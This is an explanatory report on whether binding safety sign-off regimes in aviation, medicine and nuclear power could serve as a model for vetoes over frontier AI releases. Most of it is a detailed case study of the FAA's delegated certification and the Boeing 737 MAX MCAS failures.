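# Safety sign-off authority in aviation, nuclear power and medicine as a model for vetoes over AI releases

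## What a binding safety sign-off is

A binding safety sign-off is an approval that a product must have before anyone may sell or operate it. An airline cannot carry passengers in a new type of aircraft until an aviation authority has certified the design. A drug company cannot market a new medicine until a medicines agency has authorised it, and a nuclear power plant needs an operating licence. Sign-off authority is the power to give or refuse such approvals. Some researchers and politicians want somebody to hold the same power over frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The AI Now Institute's *Why an Independent Agency and Why the FDA* includes a passage in which Markus Anderljung and colleagues describe a government licence for wide deployment of these models and note that licences are already common in air travel, power generation, drug manufacturing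 and banking.

### Advice, review and approval

Suppose a company has built an electric air taxi, the Heron, and wants to start carrying passengers in June. The battery has overheated twice in 400 test charges.

The company's safety engineer studies the two incidents and writes to the chief executive that the launch should wait until autumn. The memo is only advice, so the chief executive is free to launch in June, and does so after judging the risk to be small.

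Suppose a law also requires the company to give a battery to an outside laboratory, which must publish its findings. The laboratory reproduces the fault and traces it to hot weather. This is review, and it can have a considerable influence on the company, because insurers, customers and journalists will read the report and the company may postpone the launch out of embarrassment. But the company may still launch in June without breaking any rule.

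Finally, suppose the law forbids passenger flights without a certificate from the aviation authority. The authority reads the same laboratory report on the battery as in the second case and refuses to issue one. The Heron cannot carry passengers, whatever the chief executive thinks of the risk. This is binding approval, and the authority that can refuse it holds a launch veto, which is the power to stop a release against the wishes of those who want it.

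Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, use the term "approval regulation" for a regime in which a regulator makes a firm test its product and then uses the results to decide whether the firm may proceed. They distinguish it from rules that require tests, audits or disclosure but not permission, such as a 2023 US executive order, since revoked, that made developers of certain powerful models report test results to the government. They argue that testing and the veto strengthen each other. A regulator that needs the results for a decision has a reason to check how the firm ran the tests. A firm will test more if it expects the regulator to judge the product more strictly than the firm would. A firm with more products on the way also wants to keep the regulator's good opinion, especially in medicines, where the newest products earn the most.

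An AI company's safety team can have a charter, formal reports and a place in every launch decision and still only advise, so its role is easy to mistake for a veto. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which sets the company's rules for models that might cause severe harm, gives this kind of role to a Safety Advisory Group made up of company leaders. The group receives one report on what a model can do and another on the planned safeguards. It can recommend deployment, ask for more evidence, or find the safeguards insufficient and propose changes. All its recommendations go to OpenAI's leadership, which can approve or reject them, while a committee of the board oversees the decisions. The group has the final say on some matters, such as whether the framework covers a doubtful case, but not on release.

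A company can also rewrite rules it made for itself, whereas the Heron's maker cannot rewrite aviation law. In May 2026, OpenAI still called the framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks (OpenAI, 2026). By August, the company was replacing much of it, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026).

In November 2026, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that four outside research organisations (Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce) would work on site to evaluate its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring. The laboratory did this kind of evaluation for the Heron's battery.

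### Five questions to ask of any sign-off

Even binding approvals differ a great deal in strength. Most of the differences lie in what happens if nobody decides, who must supply the evidence, who signs, who can override the signer, and whether anyone can withdraw the approval later.

A default rule determines what happens if the regulator does not respond. For example, it determines whether the Heron may fly if the aviation authority loses its file. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for licensing frontier models, defines approval regulation as a system in which a firm cannot legally market a product without explicit approval, so the product stays off the market if the regulator does not respond. A statute can instead let the product go ahead unless the regulator objects in time. The US drug law of 1938 gave the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) 60 days to refuse a new medicine. The choice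 matters most when reviewers have too much work, because a backlog holds up good products under the first rule and lets bad ones through under the second.

The burden of proof determines who loses when the evidence is thin. Two overheated batteries in 400 charges show neither that the Heron is safe nor that it is dangerous. The company must test further if it carries the burden, but if the authority carries it, the authority must prove a danger from data that are mostly on the company's computers. In medicines, the developer carries the burden. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Mission critical* (2023), a briefing on how Britain regulates other technologies, describes rules that require a developer to supply sufficiently positive evidence before a product goes on sale or even enters the next phase of development. Whoever carries the burden also pays most of the bill, since the main cost of such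 regimes, according to Carpenter and Ezell, is the experiments and not the regulator's decision. The AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) adds that a drug company has a stronger motive to satisfy its regulator, because otherwise it has nothing to sell, whereas a large technology company can budget for a fine.

The default rule and the burden of proof can be set separately. For example, a law could ground the Heron until the authority decides, but still require the authority to approve it unless the authority can prove a danger.

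A binding safety sign-off must come from someone outsiders can identify. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a review that scores companies' published safety rules, withheld a higher mark from Meta's framework because it gives too little detail on which bodies take part in the three stages of its process (planning, evaluating and mitigating, and deciding). Without that detail, outsiders can't tell whether the person who decides on safety is also responsible for the launch date.

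An override is a decision by someone more senior to approve or refuse against the judgement of the responsible reviewer. A minister who can ground the Heron after the authority has passed it adds a second check, but if the minister can also order the certificate over the authority's refusal, that refusal is no longer binding. It also matters whether an override leaves a record. At OpenAI, leadership can reject the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation in the ordinary course of business, though the 2025 framework provides for a record of the group's reasoning, and employees may ask for a summary of its recommendation.

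The FDA can also demand new warnings on a drug's label or take the drug off the market after approving it, which, as Carpenter and Ezell observe, makes the first approval reversible in practice. To use that power well, the agency inspects factories, collects reports of harm and can order further trials after approval. A regulator that can withdraw a product can accept somewhat more doubt at the start than one whose first decision is final.

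### Who holds the power

The holder of sign-off authority is usually a public regulator with statutory powers. The Ada Lovelace Institute found that every British regime it looked at, from medicines to aviation to nuclear energy, rested on legislation rather than on voluntary standards alone. These regulators are large. In 2022 the Civil Aviation Authority had about 1,270 staff and a budget of roughly £140 million, and the Office for Nuclear Regulation had 671 staff and about £90 million. A good part of this spending goes on experts who understand the technical details well enough to challenge the applicant's engineers.

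A regulator that cannot afford enough such people can use the company's employees instead, an arrangement called delegation. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) does this on a large scale because, it says, it lacks the resources to keep up with an expanding industry. American law lets the agency delegate matters connected with issuing certificates, including the tests and inspections that come first, to "a qualified private person". The FAA's *Delegated Organizations* explains that this person may be a whole company, under a programme named Organization Designation Authorization (ODA). The US Code, in the copy published by CustomsMobile, defines an ODA unit as two or more individuals who carry out these functions under the supervision of the authorised organisation. If the Heron's maker held such an authorisation, the engineer who found the battery compliant could be the maker's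 employee and legally act for the head of the FAA. The agency still oversees its delegates, which the FAA's *Order VS1100.2C* describes as reviewing how they perform. Critics of delegation usually begin with the Boeing 737 MAX, two of which crashed within five months.

The law can also place the duty on one named individual. In the European Union, a manufacturer of medicines must have a Qualified Person, a professional with prescribed training who certifies each batch before it goes on sale. The company pays this person's salary, as it pays a delegated engineer's, but the Qualified Person's duty comes directly from the law and is not delegated by a regulator. A Qualified Person who certifies a batch improperly can face personal consequences. Every batch needs this certificate even after a public authority has authorised the medicine.

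### How an AI model reaches the public

An aircraft or a medicine has a fairly clear moment of release. A frontier model arrives by degrees.

Developers first train the model, using large numbers of specialised chips over weeks or months to adjust its weights, the enormous set of numbers that determines how it behaves. During training, they test saved copies to see what the model can do.

In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) define internal deployment as making a system available only to the organisation that developed it. They expect the most advanced systems to be deployed this way first, and some never to be released. Developers increasingly use highly capable models internally to automate AI research, with limited outside oversight, according to Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*

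The next step is often limited access, in which selected customers or outside testers can use the model. Pre-deployment evaluations take place before and during this stage, and test the model's dangerous abilities and the safeguards meant to contain them. With general release, anyone who signs up can use the model through an app or connect their own software to it. Companies divide the process differently. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, has only three stages: research, internal deployment and external deployment.

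A launch veto that applies only to general release therefore comes late, when the model may already have been in use inside the company for some time. Several proposals would add an earlier check. *Certified Safe* would have a regulator authorise the training run before it starts, partly because thieves can steal a model as soon as it exists. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, calls for structured safety documentation before a developer continues any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the kind of training that rewards a model for good results. OpenAI would ideally like the documents to form a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

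Developers normally keep a model's weights on computers they control and give customers access over the internet, so they can change the model or switch it off. Anthropic's Claude Fable was unavailable for weeks in 2026 over safety concerns and then returned with new guardrails, according to the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. But a developer can also publish the weights, which amount to a single computer file. *Certified Safe* points out that anyone who has the file is in practice as well placed as if they had trained the model themselves. They can run it on their own machines, train it further to strip out its safeguards, and pass it on, and their copies will keep working even if the developer deletes the original. No regulator can usefully withdraw approval from such a model, so a decision to publish weights has to be right the first time. OpenAI's 2025 framework lists the release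 of weights among the changes that can require a fresh assessment, even for a model already in use.

Could a binding sign-off like those for aircraft, reactors and medicines also govern the release of frontier models? That depends partly on who can stop a release today, inside the companies and in government, and what happens when they try. It also depends on which features of the older systems still work for software that its maker uses before selling it and may be unable to recall. An aviation authority can refuse the Heron by pointing to acceptance criteria, written before the review, for what a battery must withstand. But the Cato Institute complained of the American government's 2026 evaluations of frontier models that "no one knows what would make them safe enough to release." The central question is whether a launch veto can work before anyone has settled that standard.

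## How aircraft makers' employees certify aircraft for the FAA

The FAA approves an airliner's design with a type certificate, the factory with a production certificate, and each finished aircraft with an airworthiness certificate. The manufacturer's employees do most of the checking for these approvals on the FAA's behalf.

### From application to airworthiness certificate

The FAA's *How it Works* (2026) divides the process into seven phases. In the first, the maker of the Heron, the air taxi with the overheating battery, would brief the agency on its design and apply for a type certificate. The FAA would then set the certification basis, the list of rules that this design has to meet.

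Next, the company drafts certification plans. For each rule, it proposes how to show compliance, such as by a test, an analysis or a simulation, and the FAA evaluates the proposal and sets the acceptance criteria. For the Heron's battery, engineers might overheat one cell on purpose, and the battery would pass if the fire stayed in that cell. The company then knows the criteria before it pays for the test, and it can't easily loosen them after a bad result.

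The company builds prototypes and tests them on the ground and in the air. FAA inspectors check that each prototype matches the drawings, because testing a prototype with a different battery would reveal little about the battery in the design.

In aircraft certification, the applicant shows compliance by supplying data and safety assessments. Somebody acting for the government then makes a finding of compliance, a judgement that the evidence satisfies a given rule. A project involves many such findings, and the FAA delegates them to company employees.

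At the end of the process, the company must certify that it has complied with all applicable requirements. Under the FAA's rules, an applicant that submits the design, test reports and computations needed to show compliance is "entitled to a type certificate". The company carries the burden of proof, but has a legal claim to the certificate if it meets that burden.

The textbook *Airworthiness* points out that a type certificate does not authorise anyone to operate an aircraft. To mass-produce the Heron, the company also needs a production certificate, for which the FAA examines its quality system and its control of suppliers. Each finished Heron then needs its own airworthiness certificate. According to *Certification Procedures for Products and Articles* in the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations, this kind of approval certifies that an aircraft conforms to its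 approved design and is in a condition for safe operation. Even after certification, the company must tell the FAA within 24 hours of determining that a defect has caused, for example, a fire or a brake failure.

### The one-in-a-billion standard

An airliner's certification basis includes a general safety rule for equipment and systems (14 CFR 25.1309). To comply, engineers list the aircraft's failure conditions, meaning the ways failures could affect the aircraft and the people in it, and rank them by severity. The worse the effect, the rarer the condition has to be. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), an advisory circular on how to meet the rule, sorts failure conditions into five severity classes.

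| Class | Typical effect | Permitted frequency | Upper limit per flight hour, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | Inconvenience | Any | None |
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins, discomfort | Probable | About 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Significantly smaller safety margins, possible injuries | Remote | About 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Much smaller safety margins, serious or fatal injuries to a few people | Extremely remote | About 1 in 10 million |
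| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, normally with loss of the aircraft | Extremely improbable | About 1 in 1 billion |

The rule also forbids any design in which a single failure leads to a catastrophe. A company can't normally justify such a design by arguing that the failure is very unlikely.

The one-in-a-billion figure goes back to British regulators who worked on Concorde, and the FAA retraces their reasoning in the circular. In the 1960s they put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours. They estimated that roughly a tenth of those accidents came from the design of aircraft systems, so Concorde's systems should cause fewer than one severe accident in ten million hours. That limit applied to all the catastrophic failure conditions added together, and the regulators found it impractical to analyse every hazard in order to check the total. They therefore assumed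 that an aircraft had no more than a hundred such conditions and gave each an equal share:

10⁻⁶ × 1/10 × 1/100 = 10⁻⁹ per flight hour

The accident rate and the tenth were rough estimates, and the hundred was a convenient assumption. The FAA still adopted the approach in 1982, and it has kept the numbers because aircraft designed this way have proved acceptably safe in service. The standard is credible more because of those decades of flying than because of how the numbers were derived.

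Suppose airlines buy 1,000 aircraft of one type and fly each for 3,000 hours a year over 30 years. The fleet flies 90 million hours, so a failure condition at the limit has about a 9 per cent chance of ever occurring. This roughly fits the FAA's verbal definition of an "extremely improbable" condition as one not expected to occur in the operating life of all aircraft of the type. But a hundred such conditions would cause about nine catastrophic accidents on average. The FAA does not treat the figures as targets for the accident rate.

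No test programme could fly long enough to observe such a low rate, so engineers calculate it from the failure rates of individual parts. Suppose an aircraft crashes only if two sensors fail in the same hour, and each sensor fails once in 100,000 hours. If the failures are independent, both sensors will fail in the same hour once in ten billion hours, a tenth of the rate the limit allows. But if ice blocks both sensors together once every ten million hours, the aircraft will crash 100 times as often as the limit allows. The FAA therefore expects engineers to look for common causes and to justify their assumptions. A calculated rate below one in a billion hours is not enough if experience indicates that the failure can happen.

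This method works poorly for software and pilots. Engineers often cannot test a complex system in every possible state, so the FAA accepts evidence that the company developed it by a disciplined process, and expects more rigour where a malfunction would do more harm. The FAA does not consider it feasible to estimate the probability of pilot error. Instead, it lets analysts assume that pilots will handle a failure if they would recognise it and could respond without exceptional skill or strength. Wrong assumptions about pilots' responses contributed to both 737 MAX crashes, according to *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure.

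### Designs the rules did not foresee

Rules for aircraft that burn fuel may not cover a battery large enough to power flight. In a case like the Heron's, the FAA can issue special conditions, which are rules for one design with novel or unusual features. They become part of the certification basis, and the company must show that it complies with them as with any other rule. The FAA can also grant an exemption, or accept an unconventional feature that provides an equivalent level of safety.

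Special conditions allow the FAA to approve new technology long before it revises its general rules. The general criteria for system safety dated from 1970, when aircraft systems were much less integrated than they are now. As flight controls changed, the FAA dealt with the changes through special conditions and findings of equivalent safety. In the 1990s it asked advisory groups to propose better general rules. It received a consistent set of recommendations in 2010 and issued the final rule, *System Safety Assessments* (2024), 14 years later. European regulators had adopted some of the changes in 2003.

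This arrangement works only if somebody notices that a design is novel. Until the 2024 rule, American regulations did not prevent the FAA from certifying an airliner in which a latent failure, one that goes undetected when it occurs, could combine with a second failure to cause a catastrophe. The FAA acknowledges that weak standards for latent failures contributed to some past accidents, incidents and service problems. Case-by-case rules also make certification less predictable for the companies. But even for a novel design, the FAA writes the requirement before anyone judges whether the evidence meets it.

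### Who makes the findings

The FAA first delegated findings to individual designees. *Title 14 Part 183* of the Code of Federal Regulations still provides for several kinds of designee, including engineering representatives and manufacturing inspection representatives. In *Establishment of Organization Designation Authorization Procedures* (2004), the FAA proposed to let organisations give more kinds of approval and to standardise how they did so. It adopted the Organization Designation Authorization (ODA) rules the following year. By late 2025 there were 75 ODA holders, according to the Federal Register (2025).

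The company selects the members of the ODA unit that makes its findings. Under the U.S. Code, a member at a company that designs aircraft must be its employee, contractor or consultant, or work for one of its suppliers, so the industry pays the member. Since January 2022 the FAA has had to approve each new member at these companies, normally within 30 days of applying, and it can withdraw its approval at any time. With the FAA's permission, a candidate may start work while the application is pending. If the FAA then rejects the candidate, it must review every decision that person made.

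The company also supervises the unit from day to day. According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, Boeing's lead ODA administrator while it was developing the 737 MAX was a company vice-president responsible for safety, security and compliance at the airliner division.

The FAA assigns a team to supervise each ODA holder. These teams used to conduct audits on a fixed schedule. Under the FAA's *Organization Designation Authorization Procedures* (2025), the order that now governs the programme, they plan inspections throughout the year according to risk. According to the FAA's *Questions and Answers (Q&A)* (2025), the agency rates the severity of each delegated task and measures likelihood by the number of unresolved corrective actions. This directs inspectors to known problems, but a company that has not found its own problems could receive a better rating than one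 that has.

The FAA also approves the unit's procedures manual, and the unit can perform only the functions listed there. The agency can reserve any finding for its own staff, and no unit member may issue an approval that depends on that finding until the staff have made it. These limits come from the eCFR's *Organization Designation Authorization* (2005), which also lets the FAA inspect an ODA holder at any time and suspend or end its authorisation for any reason. The FAA itself sets the certification basis, issues special conditions and grants the type certificate.

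Within those limits, manufacturers do more than 90 per cent of the certification work on new aircraft and parts. AVweb, an aviation news site, attributes this figure to a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. The figure measures how much work is delegated, not how important that work is to safety. If the FAA delegated nine findings on cabin fittings and kept a tenth on flight controls, it would still have delegated 90 per cent of the findings.

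### Why the FAA delegates, and the conflict of interest

The engineers who designed the Heron's battery understand it better than a visiting official could after a few weeks. The FAA's engineers also have other companies' projects to review, while a colleague in the company's own unit can start on a test report as soon as it is ready. If the FAA had to make every finding itself, it would need many more specialists, or the maker would wait longer for its certificate.

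Delegating to companies also leaves the FAA with fewer people to manage. In its 2025 order, the FAA gives this as a reason to prefer organisations to individual designees, according to the National Air Transportation Association's notice *FAA Updates ODA Procedures for Part 135* (2025). Manufacturers have supported the policy. At a congressional hearing, a Boeing vice-president thanked the FAA for delegating more, and a Textron Aviation executive asked it to go further, AVweb reported. In a 2017 guide, the FAA and industry looked forward to "progressively less direct involvement" by the agency in applicants' compliance work.

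The person making the finding works for the company that wants a favourable one. Suppose a member of the Heron unit has to judge a repair to the battery three weeks before the June launch. If she rejects it, the company that decides her salary and her next job loses a summer's revenue. The eCFR requires the company to give her enough authority and to protect her from interference and conflicting duties. A law passed after the 737 MAX crashes also makes it illegal for supervisors at airliner manufacturers to interfere with unit members. These protections work best against open pressure from a manager, and less well when an engineer simply trusts the design team after years of working beside it or doesn't want to cause a delay.

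Regulators can also watch more of the process. When the GAO compared American and European oversight after the crashes, European Union Aviation Safety Agency officials said they oversaw the manufacturer's compliance work and all aspects of designing the aircraft.

As a safeguard, the FAA can make the most important findings itself, but it first has to recognise which ones they are. It learns about a new design largely from the applicant's briefings and safety assessments. If those understate a hazard, the agency may delegate a finding that its own engineers should have made.

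## The Boeing 737 MAX and the failure of delegated sign-off

The FAA delegated sign-off on the safety documents for new flight-control software on the Boeing 737 MAX without fully understanding what the software could do. The software later contributed to two crashes that killed all 346 people on board. The Joint Authorities Technical Review, a team from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities, retraced the approval in *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019). The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure investigated separately for 18 months and obtained about 600,000 pages of records from Boeing, the FAA, airlines and others.

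### What MCAS did

Boeing developed the MAX to compete with Airbus's A320neo. It was the fourth generation of an aircraft the FAA first certified in 1967. Its engines were larger than those on earlier 737s and sat in a different position, which made the aircraft less stable in certain conditions. The MAX might not have met the FAA's handling rules without help from software, so Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS).

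MCAS responded to the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air. If this angle becomes too large, the wing stalls and loses lift. When a sensor indicated a high angle, MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down without any command from the pilots. The MAX had two of these sensors, but MCAS used only one. A single faulty sensor could therefore make MCAS repeatedly push down the nose of an aircraft that was flying normally.

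Boeing first designed MCAS for tight turns at high speed. Test flights then revealed unacceptable behaviour near a stall at low speed, and in March 2016 two senior managers approved a redesign that gave MCAS more power to move the stabiliser in slow flight. Christopher Hart, who chaired the Joint Authorities Technical Review, said the change turned a "relatively benign" system into a "much more aggressive" one. Boeing did not analyse how the redesigned system might fail.

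On 28 October 2018, a mechanic in Indonesia replaced one of the sensors on a Lion Air MAX. On the next flight, the new sensor gave a false reading and MCAS began to push the nose down. A third pilot travelling in the cockpit recognised the problem and told the crew to cut the electric power to the stabiliser. They landed safely, but the captain did not record in the maintenance log that they had used the cut-out switches. The next day, MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times while another crew fought it, and the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea with 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019, a false reading triggered MCAS four times on an Ethiopian Airlines MAX, which crashed six minutes after take-off, killing 157 people. The FAA grounded the MAX three days later, after China, the European Union and Canada had done so.

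Critics of the two airlines blamed poor maintenance and inexperienced pilots. The Ethiopian first officer had only 207 hours on the 737, but each of the other three pilots had more than 4,000.

### Four seconds or ten

Boeing had to rate the severity of a false activation of MCAS, and the rating depended on how quickly pilots would respond. FAA guidance assumed four seconds. In November 2012, a Boeing test pilot in a flight simulator took more than ten seconds to respond and called the result "catastrophic". In its final form, MCAS moved the stabiliser at 0.27 degrees per second, so the stabiliser would move about 1.1 degrees if the pilot responded in four seconds and more than twice as far if the pilot took ten.

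One simulator session can't show how quickly airline pilots respond in general, and this one took place more than three years before Boeing made MCAS more powerful. But it gave Boeing a good reason to test more pilots, especially after the redesign. Boeing included the result in at least six internal documents between 2015 and 2018. The House committee found no evidence that the company shared it with the FAA, airlines or pilots.

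Boeing's safety assessment classified the MCAS malfunction as hazardous, one class below catastrophic. This allowed MCAS to rely on a single sensor, because the FAA's ban on single-failure designs covers only catastrophic effects. If Boeing had accepted that an airline pilot might take ten seconds to respond, it would have had to classify the malfunction as catastrophic and either make MCAS compare both sensors or find another way to keep the plane safe if one failed.

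Boeing's arithmetic also made the hazardous limit of one in ten million flight hours easier to meet. The company took credit for the small chance that the aircraft would be in a certain part of its flight envelope, the range of speeds and manoeuvres in which it can fly, and put that chance at one in a thousand. The malfunction itself could then be a thousand times more frequent than the limit:

10⁻⁴ × 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁷ per flight hour

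The Joint Authorities Technical Review called this a non-standard approach. In its view, the guidance gave the one-in-a-thousand figure to help engineers choose test flights, not to lower the calculated failure rates. A false reading could also set off MCAS during an ordinary climb, as it did in both crashes.

Boeing was no stricter when it tested the MAX's handling with the stabiliser out of position. It assumed the stabiliser would move for three seconds at 0.2 degrees per second, or 0.6 degrees in all, although MCAS moved it faster.

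### What the FAA knew

In 2013 the FAA initially delegated 28 of 87 certification tasks to Boeing and kept the rest for its own staff. By November 2016, four months before it approved the aircraft, it had delegated 79 of 91. The system safety documents related to MCAS were among the work it first kept and later delegated.

The FAA office that oversaw Boeing had 24 engineers, only six of them senior. Boeing's ODA unit had about 1,500 members, company employees then called authorised representatives. The office also had to cover the 747, 767, 777 and 787, with two technical staff for each programme.

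Those engineers would have struggled to learn about MCAS from Boeing's paperwork. Boeing spread its description over several documents, many of them revisions of papers for the previous 737, and did not update the certification plans when it extended MCAS to low speeds. The FAA received only a summary of the hazard assessment, too late to influence the design, and the assumptions behind the assessment stayed in Boeing's internal files. The Joint Authorities Technical Review concluded that FAA specialists would not have learned from the documents which signals MCAS used or how far it could move the stabiliser.

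Hours after its managers approved the redesign of MCAS, Boeing asked the FAA to let it remove the system from the pilots' operating manual. The FAA officials who agreed to the removal learned of the redesign only after the Lion Air crash. The House committee could not establish whether Boeing had coordinated the approval and the request.

Boeing had a financial reason to keep attention away from MCAS. It had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of at least $1 million per aircraft if the FAA required simulator training for pilots moving to the MAX from the previous model. Southwest had 200 firm orders and options on 191 more, so the discount could have cost Boeing between $200 million and nearly $400 million. In June 2013, Boeing employees planned to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system, because a new function might have "a greater certification and training impact". An authorised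 representative, whose job was to act for the FAA, agreed with the plan.

### Warnings that stayed inside Boeing

Some of Boeing's authorised representatives noticed the dangers of MCAS. In 2015, one asked whether it was "vulnerable to single AOA [angle of attack] sensor failures". In June 2016, MCAS worked against a pilot's attempts to adjust the stabiliser during a test flight. A representative raised concerns, including about faulty sensor readings, but his colleagues, particularly the test pilots, discounted them. Another engineer asked whether repeated activation was a safety issue. A colleague didn't think so, but added that a pilot who fought MCAS might gradually end up with the stabiliser far out of position.

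The representative who raised concerns in 2016 did not tell the FAA. At least four representatives also knew about the ten-second simulator result, and the House committee found no evidence that any of them reported it. The committee accepted that not every failure to report broke FAA rules. Boeing's procedures also discouraged direct contact with the FAA. Representatives could approach FAA staff themselves only to clarify a technical method of showing compliance, and they raised other matters through managers and advisers. The FAA had partly intended this, because it wanted its specialists to receive fewer enquiries.

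Michael Teal, the chief project engineer, approved the 2016 redesign. He later told the committee he had not known that MCAS relied on one sensor, that it could activate repeatedly, or that a test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond. He said he had relied on the programme's engineers, none of whom reported to him. Good sign-off requires a named person to give approval, and Teal did so, but without knowing the facts that should have determined his decision.

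In 2016 Boeing surveyed its representatives about "undue pressure", and a whistleblower later gave the results to the committee. Of those who responded, 39 per cent perceived such pressure and 29 per cent worried about the consequences of reporting it. The survey measured perceptions among those who chose to answer, so it can't show how often pressure changed a finding. But people who fear the consequences of reporting pressure are less likely to report it, so official complaints at Boeing would have understated the problem.

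In another case, Boeing discovered in August 2017 that an alert included in the MAX's approved design did not work on more than 80 per cent of the fleet. The alert was supposed to warn pilots when the aircraft's two sensors disagreed. An authorised representative agreed to a plan to postpone the repair until 2020, and Boeing told neither the FAA nor its customers about the fault until after the Lion Air crash. Boeing blamed its software supplier, but the committee found that Boeing had tested the software itself in 2015 and missed the fault.

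### When FAA managers overruled their specialists

FAA specialists did not know about the MCAS redesign, so they could not object to it. They did object to other Boeing designs, and their managers overruled them in Boeing's favor. The House committee found that specialists in such cases had judged a design potentially unsafe and contrary to FAA regulations. Its two examples are the rudder cables on the 737 MAX and lightning protection on the 787. Neither dispute concerned MCAS, so these overrides did not cause the crashes, but they suggest that a fully informed specialist might still have been overruled.

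Two cases do not establish a bias, since a manager can have good reasons to overrule a specialist. The committee also had a survey that MITRE, a non-profit research organisation, conducted for the FAA between October 2019 and February 2020. MITRE invited all 7,147 employees of the FAA's aviation safety organisation to take part and held 25 focus groups. In the aircraft certification service, 56 per cent of respondents believed outside pressure got in the way of safety decisions. One employee said companies "just keep going up the chain until they get the answers they want."

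Only a quarter of the staff responded, and the MAX was grounded at the time, so unhappy employees may have been more likely to take part. But respondents complained mostly about senior leaders, and about 71 per cent believed that their immediate manager supported safety.

### Competing explanations

Three unions representing FAA staff warned against relying on delegation in February 2017, a month before the agency certified the MAX. They argued that expecting a company with large financial incentives always to make the right finding "contradicts human nature". The House committee likewise concluded that the FAA had delegated too much. The Joint Authorities Technical Review disagreed in part about whether delegation itself was at fault. It observed that most aviation authorities delegate, and that the extent of delegation does not in itself compromise safety if the regulator stays involved.

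The history of MCAS partly supports both views. Boeing's representatives knew the aircraft well enough to ask about the single sensor, and that knowledge is the main argument for using a company's own engineers. But they raised their doubts with colleagues who wanted to finish the aircraft. An FAA engineer with the same doubts would have had less to fear from Boeing and could have withheld the finding.

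The committee also accused Boeing of a "culture of concealment". Boeing replied that it had no obligation to give the FAA the internal documents containing the simulator result. The committee agreed, but called the company's silence inexcusable and argued for a disclosure rule.

More information would have helped the FAA only if it had staff who could use it. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that some engineers in the FAA's Boeing office had limited knowledge of key technical aspects of the MAX. It also found that the FAA had very few certification staff who specialised in human factors, the study of how people interact with machines, although the decisive assumption about MCAS was about human factors.

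Another explanation is that the rules themselves were at fault. Boeing and the FAA suggested that the certification had complied with FAA regulations, and the committee took this as proof that the regulations were inadequate. Hart likewise wrote that "compliance with every applicable regulation and standard does not necessarily ensure safety." As a modified version of an older aircraft, the MAX did not have to meet every current requirement, and some of the rules that applied to it dated from 1967. The FAA also excused Boeing from installing a modern system that helps pilots prioritise several simultaneous warnings, because it accepted that the system would be impractical and expensive on a 737. The review team found that Boeing had followed the rule on modified aircraft, but that the rule did not require anyone to analyse how all the changes interacted.

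The MAX may not have complied. The review team thought MCAS might count as a stall identification system, and such a system is unacceptable under FAA guidance if a single failure can trigger it.

The MCAS sign-off seems to have failed more because the FAA lacked information than because it lacked rules. The FAA could have applied its single-failure rule if it had known about MCAS's reliance on one sensor and the ten-second pilot response. But the FAA's own guidance assumed that pilots would respond within four seconds. That wrong assumption kept the malfunction out of the catastrophic class and let Boeing meet the acceptance criteria on paper.

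### The 2020 reform act

In its own review of the MAX, the FAA (2021) listed the single sensor and the repeated commands as the first two safety issues. Boeing changed MCAS to compare both sensors and to activate only once each time the angle becomes too high. The FAA let the aircraft fly again in November 2020, and a month later Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. Its main provisions on certification are these:

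| Subject | What the act does |
|---|---|
| Disclosure | Makes manufacturers of airliners give the FAA safety-critical information, including how any system that can change the flight path without a pilot's command works and fails |
| Limits on delegation | Stops the FAA from delegating findings on a critical design feature until it has checked the assumptions about human behaviour |
| ODA units | Gives the FAA approval of new members, has it assign advisers to each unit, and protects members' right to talk to FAA staff |
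| Interference | Forbids supervisors at airliner manufacturers to obstruct unit members |
| Disputes | Creates a formal appeal against certification decisions and restricts private contact between the company and the officials who hear it |
| Modified aircraft | Tells the FAA to re-examine, with foreign authorities, how it certifies changes to old designs |
| Crew alerting | Requires newly certified airliners to have a system that helps pilots prioritise warnings, after a two-year grace period |
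| Company safety systems | Orders a rule that makes manufacturers manage safety risks systematically and give employees a confidential way to report them |
| Whistleblowers | Extends legal protection to manufacturers' employees |
| FAA staff | Authorises money to recruit engineers, inspectors and human-factors specialists |
| Outside review | Sets up an expert panel on the safety culture of companies that hold ODAs for airliners |

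The disclosure provision would have required Boeing to explain MCAS to the FAA. The limits on delegation would have required the agency to examine the four-second assumption before letting Boeing make the finding. Both provisions still depend on someone recognising that a feature is critical, and Boeing and the FAA both failed to treat MCAS as critical. The act also leaves delegation and its conflict of interest in place.

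The grace period for the crew-alerting requirement ended in December 2022, before the FAA had certified the MAX 7 and the MAX 10, the smallest and largest versions. Congress later exempted both on condition that Boeing make other safety improvements across the MAX fleet. The FAA certified the MAX 10 in October 2026, which triggered the new requirements for the fleet (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10*).

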